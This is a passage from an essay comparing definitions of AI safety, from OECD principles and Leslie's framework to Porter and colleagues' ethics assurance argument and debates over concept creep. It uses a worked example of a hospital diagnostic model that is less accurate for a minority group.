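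In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Whether they can depends on the organisation using the system as well as on the system's design. A hospital that has dismissed the doctors who used to make the diagnoses can't safely switch off its model, even if the software is easy to shut down.

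### Leslie's wider framework

Leslie's guide also surrounds safety with other requirements. It opens with a table of six kinds of harm that AI systems can cause:

- bias and discrimination
- denial of autonomy, recourse and rights
- outcomes that nobody can explain or justify
- invasions of privacy
- isolation and weaker social ties
- unreliable, unsafe or poor-quality outcomes

Only the last of these mentions safety, so Leslie is concerned with far more harm than the four-part definition covers.

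The guide deals with these harms in three layers. The first and most general is a set of values (respect, connect, care and protect), which Leslie draws from bioethics and human rights. A team uses them to decide whether a project is permissible. The second consists of four principles: fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Sustainability has a social part, in which the team assesses a project's effects on people and communities, and a technical part, which is safety. The third is a governance process that applies the values and principles at every stage of the project.

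Within this framework, the four-part definition doesn't need to cover every harm. A team could reject the betting company's model as impermissible before anyone measured its accuracy, or object to its effects on addicted customers under the social half of sustainability. Many objections to the definition apply only when someone uses it without the rest of the framework. That can easily happen, because a minister or buyer who hears that a system is "safe" may not ask whether it passed the other checks.

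### Ninety-five per cent accurate, but not for everyone

Suppose the hospital replaces its diagnostic model with one that is 95 per cent accurate overall. For nine-tenths of patients the new model is right 97 per cent of the time, but for the rest it is right only 77 per cent of the time, perhaps because few people with their background appear in the training data:

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%

Suppose also that doctors working without the model are right about 90 per cent of patients in both groups.

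| | Patients | Wrong diagnoses with the model | Wrong diagnoses by doctors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 27 | 90 |
| Smaller group | 100 | 23 | 10 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |

The model halves the number of wrong diagnoses overall but more than doubles it in the smaller group. That group, one-tenth of the patients, now receives almost half of the wrong diagnoses.

If the designers specified 95 per cent accuracy overall, the model meets Leslie's objective of accuracy. A test of robustness might reveal the model's lower accuracy for the smaller group, because overall accuracy would fall to 87 per cent at a clinic where half the patients belonged to that group. But under that test, the gap counts as a problem only where the mix of patients changes. Leslie's principle of fairness would cover the model's treatment of the smaller group at the original hospital.

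Similarly, under the European expert group's requirements, the model could meet the requirement of technical robustness and safety but fail the one on non-discrimination, making it safe but not trustworthy. Under UNESCO's definition, all 50 wrong diagnoses are safety risks if they lead to unwanted harm, and their unequal distribution is a separate matter of fairness. Under the OECD's principle, the model could be unsafe, but only if a 23 per cent error rate is an unreasonable risk for the patients who face it.

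If safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, whether the model is safe depends on whose risk the hospital considers. The model meets a requirement to be no more dangerous than the old system when the hospital assesses overall risk, but fails it when the hospital assesses each group separately.

The seriousness of the errors matters too. Patients in the smaller group might accept the risk of a wrong diagnosis in return for quicker results if it led only to a second blood test, but probably not if it left a tumour untreated. If a film recommender had the same gap in accuracy, people might call it unfair, but they would be unlikely to call it unsafe.

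### An argument about fair distribution

In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) propose extending the safety case into an argument that the use of a system is ethically acceptable, meaning that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. They regard safety as a subset of ethics because avoiding harm is one of several ethical concerns.

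Their example is an imaginary driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a railway station to places in a city centre. The argument begins with three inventories, each covering all the groups concerned:

- *Benefits.* Passengers travel more easily, residents may breathe cleaner air, and the companies make money.
- *Residual risks*, meaning those that remain after precautions. The taxis may injure pedestrians or record them on camera, and human taxi drivers may lose their jobs.
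- *Limits on autonomy*, meaning people's ability to live by their own reasons. A lone passenger at night, for instance, might not want the taxi to stop for a drunken stag party.

The team then looks across the three inventories for groups that bear risk with no benefit, or with very little benefit and no compensation, and for people whose autonomy the system unduly limits. If the team can't fix any of these problems by changing the taxis or how the city uses them, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that the service should not go ahead. The team also checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example because people with disabilities can't get into the taxis.

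Finally, specialists and the people affected, or representatives they trust, discuss the distribution. They move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues take this procedure, called reflective equilibrium, from the philosopher John Rawls. In the taxi example, the parties might agree if the council publishes air quality measurements and the human drivers get retraining or other work.

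The hospital's model fails an early check because the smaller group bears more risk and gets nothing in return, unless the model also brings them something like faster treatment. The hospital could instead use the model only for the larger group and let doctors diagnose everyone else. This would result in 37 wrong diagnoses in 1,000, fewer than under either of the original options, and neither group would be worse off than before the model arrived. There might still be an objection under the check on inequality, since the larger group would have a better service. The hospital could respond by collecting the data it needs to improve the model for everyone. It could also make the groups equal by lowering the larger group's accuracy to 77 per cent, but that would help nobody, and Porter and colleagues ask for an equitable distribution rather than an equal one.

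Much depends on how people interpret "reasonably". Porter and colleagues want drivers who may lose their jobs to receive some benefit or meaningful compensation, yet a bus company that wins passengers from taxis by running better buses normally owes the taxi drivers nothing. Two conscientious panels could disagree about whether job losses caused by robots are different. Powerful companies could also dominate the discussion. Porter and colleagues suggest that participants imagine not knowing which group they belong to, but a company's representative may find this difficult or be unwilling to try.

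The proposal leaves some questions of measurement open, including how much psychological harm or loss of privacy is tolerable. Porter and colleagues intend it to support human judgement rather than replace it, and acknowledge that it sets a higher threshold than much proposed regulation. Unlike an average accuracy figure, the proposal lets a reviewer see which group bears which risk.

### Which harms count

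The taxi inventories, which include lost jobs and invasions of privacy as well as injuries, are longer than the traditional list in safety engineering. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the word "safety" has spread beyond that list.

Fearnley and Habli borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It later came to include milder acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and new settings such as workplaces and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep. Fearnley and Habli find both kinds in AI safety, where "safety" has widened vertically from severe trauma to everyday emotional well-being, and horizontally to systemic injustice and the possible extinction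 of humanity.

Whether this broadens the meaning of AI safety depends on the starting point. Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, so they count existential risk as an addition. But *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, traces the focus on catastrophe back to the origin of the phrase "AI safety". People who learned the phrase in that sense would instead count biased hiring software as the addition.

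In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued for a broad view of safety. They observed that large companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems, and called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Fearnley and Habli quote their conclusion that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises the position as placing a system's risks within the larger social systems it belongs to. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), he later told a workshop that setting a goal like "safety" requires a robust understanding of incentives and power as well as technical work.

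Incentives might explain why the 95 per cent figure seemed good enough at the hospital. If the health service rewards managers for average accuracy, they have little reason to look for a group for which the model is only 77 per cent accurate. An engineer could examine the model thoroughly without learning about these incentives.

Who decides how much harm is acceptable is a separate question from which harms count. Someone could limit safety to physical injury and still insist that patients help decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could also adopt a long list of harms and decide alone how much of each to allow.

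Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as a field of research rather than as a property of a system. Research belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They compare this definition with two narrower ones, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering. They ask which best explains why existing research belongs together, and which would lead to the least harm.

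On the first point, they argue that much technical work has no special connection with catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text they learned from, and researchers study both problems with the same tools. Limiting the field to engineering would exclude other central work, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, and proposals to license large models.

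Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field without such limits can judge each project by how much harm it would prevent and consult whoever knows how to prevent it. To critics who might worry that research on catastrophes would lose out, they reply that it would still get priority if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not.

This reply assumes that people can compare the projects well. Comparing a reduction in hate speech with a small reduction in the chance of extinction requires a common scale, and researchers disagree greatly about how large the reduction in extinction risk would be. Specialisation can also be efficient. Cancer research and road safety both prevent deaths, but they hold separate conferences, and a government can fund both without merging them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case is stronger where the methods overlap, as they do for preventing hate speech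 and bomb instructions.

Their definition excludes work on whether people who hold power through AI hold it legitimately, on redress for people AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish, unless that work also aims to reduce harm. It includes research to improve the hospital's 77 per cent. But it doesn't determine whether the hospital's model is safe, because a project can aim to reduce harm and still leave too much of it.

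Others want a shorter list of harms. Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, the director of an Oxford institute for AI ethics, who complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti drew a comparison with the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, which nobody expects to also prevent discrimination or retrain people who have lost their jobs. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) describe pressure for a broader definition from governments and researchers, who consider protection from physical harm necessary but not sufficient.

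The forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* defines safety much more narrowly. It counts an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, as safe if deploying it has at most a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. The bar is deliberately low, set by people who doubt that current methods could meet it. It would be useless as a general definition of safety, because it would count the hospital's model as safe however many patients it misdiagnosed, and would do the same for a system with a 49 per cent chance of killing everyone.

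### Precision, testing and politics

The main objection to a broad definition is that it makes "safe" harder to test. A car manufacturer can count collisions, but it can't run a trial to learn whether its software weakens democracy. Fearnley and Habli report a related worry about benchmarks. If "safety" includes every good property, a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is called safetywashing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the catastrophic definition also allows safetywashing, because companies can talk about safety in the distant future while resisting regulation today. Both criticisms seem fair, and a company can avoid them only by naming the harm it claims to have reduced.

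Narrow definitions are not always easier to test. The 50 per cent threshold for AGI is precise, but nobody can measure the chance of a billion deaths by repeated trials. Most lists count unequal accuracy as a social harm, but the hospital can measure it by counting mistakes in each group. The practical difficulty is testing enough members of the smaller group. With 100 members, the measured 77 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,700 members.

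Fearnley and Habli suggest that a broader definition of safety could make safety cases clearer. When everyone assumes that safety means avoiding physical injury, a developer can leave that assumption unstated. If safety might also cover anxiety or misinformation, the developer has to specify which harms the argument addresses, for whom, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. This benefit depends on reviewers who insist on these details, because a broad definition otherwise makes it easier to be vague.

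A definition that distinguishes safety from other values also makes conflicts between them easier to see. *Safe AI and moral AI*, for example, argues that safety is conceptually independent of moral alignment, or behaviour that fits some plausible account of ethics. A lift can be safe without having moral principles, and a machine that followed a respectable moral theory might still do something dangerous.

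The choice of definition also has political effects. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that if the public equates AI safety with preventing human extinction, people who doubt that risk may resist safety measures in general. The forum post *Alignment and safety part one* argues that the United States has the opposite problem, because early work on racial and gender bias made it easier for opponents to dismiss all of AI safety as "wokeness", including concerns about unemployment and extinction.

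Whether bias counts as a safety problem can depend on how an institution describes its work. In a description that Fearnley and Habli quote, Britain's AI Safety Institute listed "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" among the properties relevant to safety. Under that description, a model with the hospital's gap in accuracy would have raised a safety question. The same model falls outside the focus of the renamed AI Security Institute, which leaves out bias.

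Habli takes a middle position, asking engineers to account for wider harms where they are causally relevant. Habli also considers it counterproductive to judge safety in isolation from fairness. If the hospital lowered the model's cut-off for the smaller group, the model would miss fewer of their tumours but send more of the group's healthy members for biopsies. A safety team that counted only missed tumours would approve the change, while a fairness team that counted only needless biopsies would reject it, so the hospital needs to consider both harms in one discussion.
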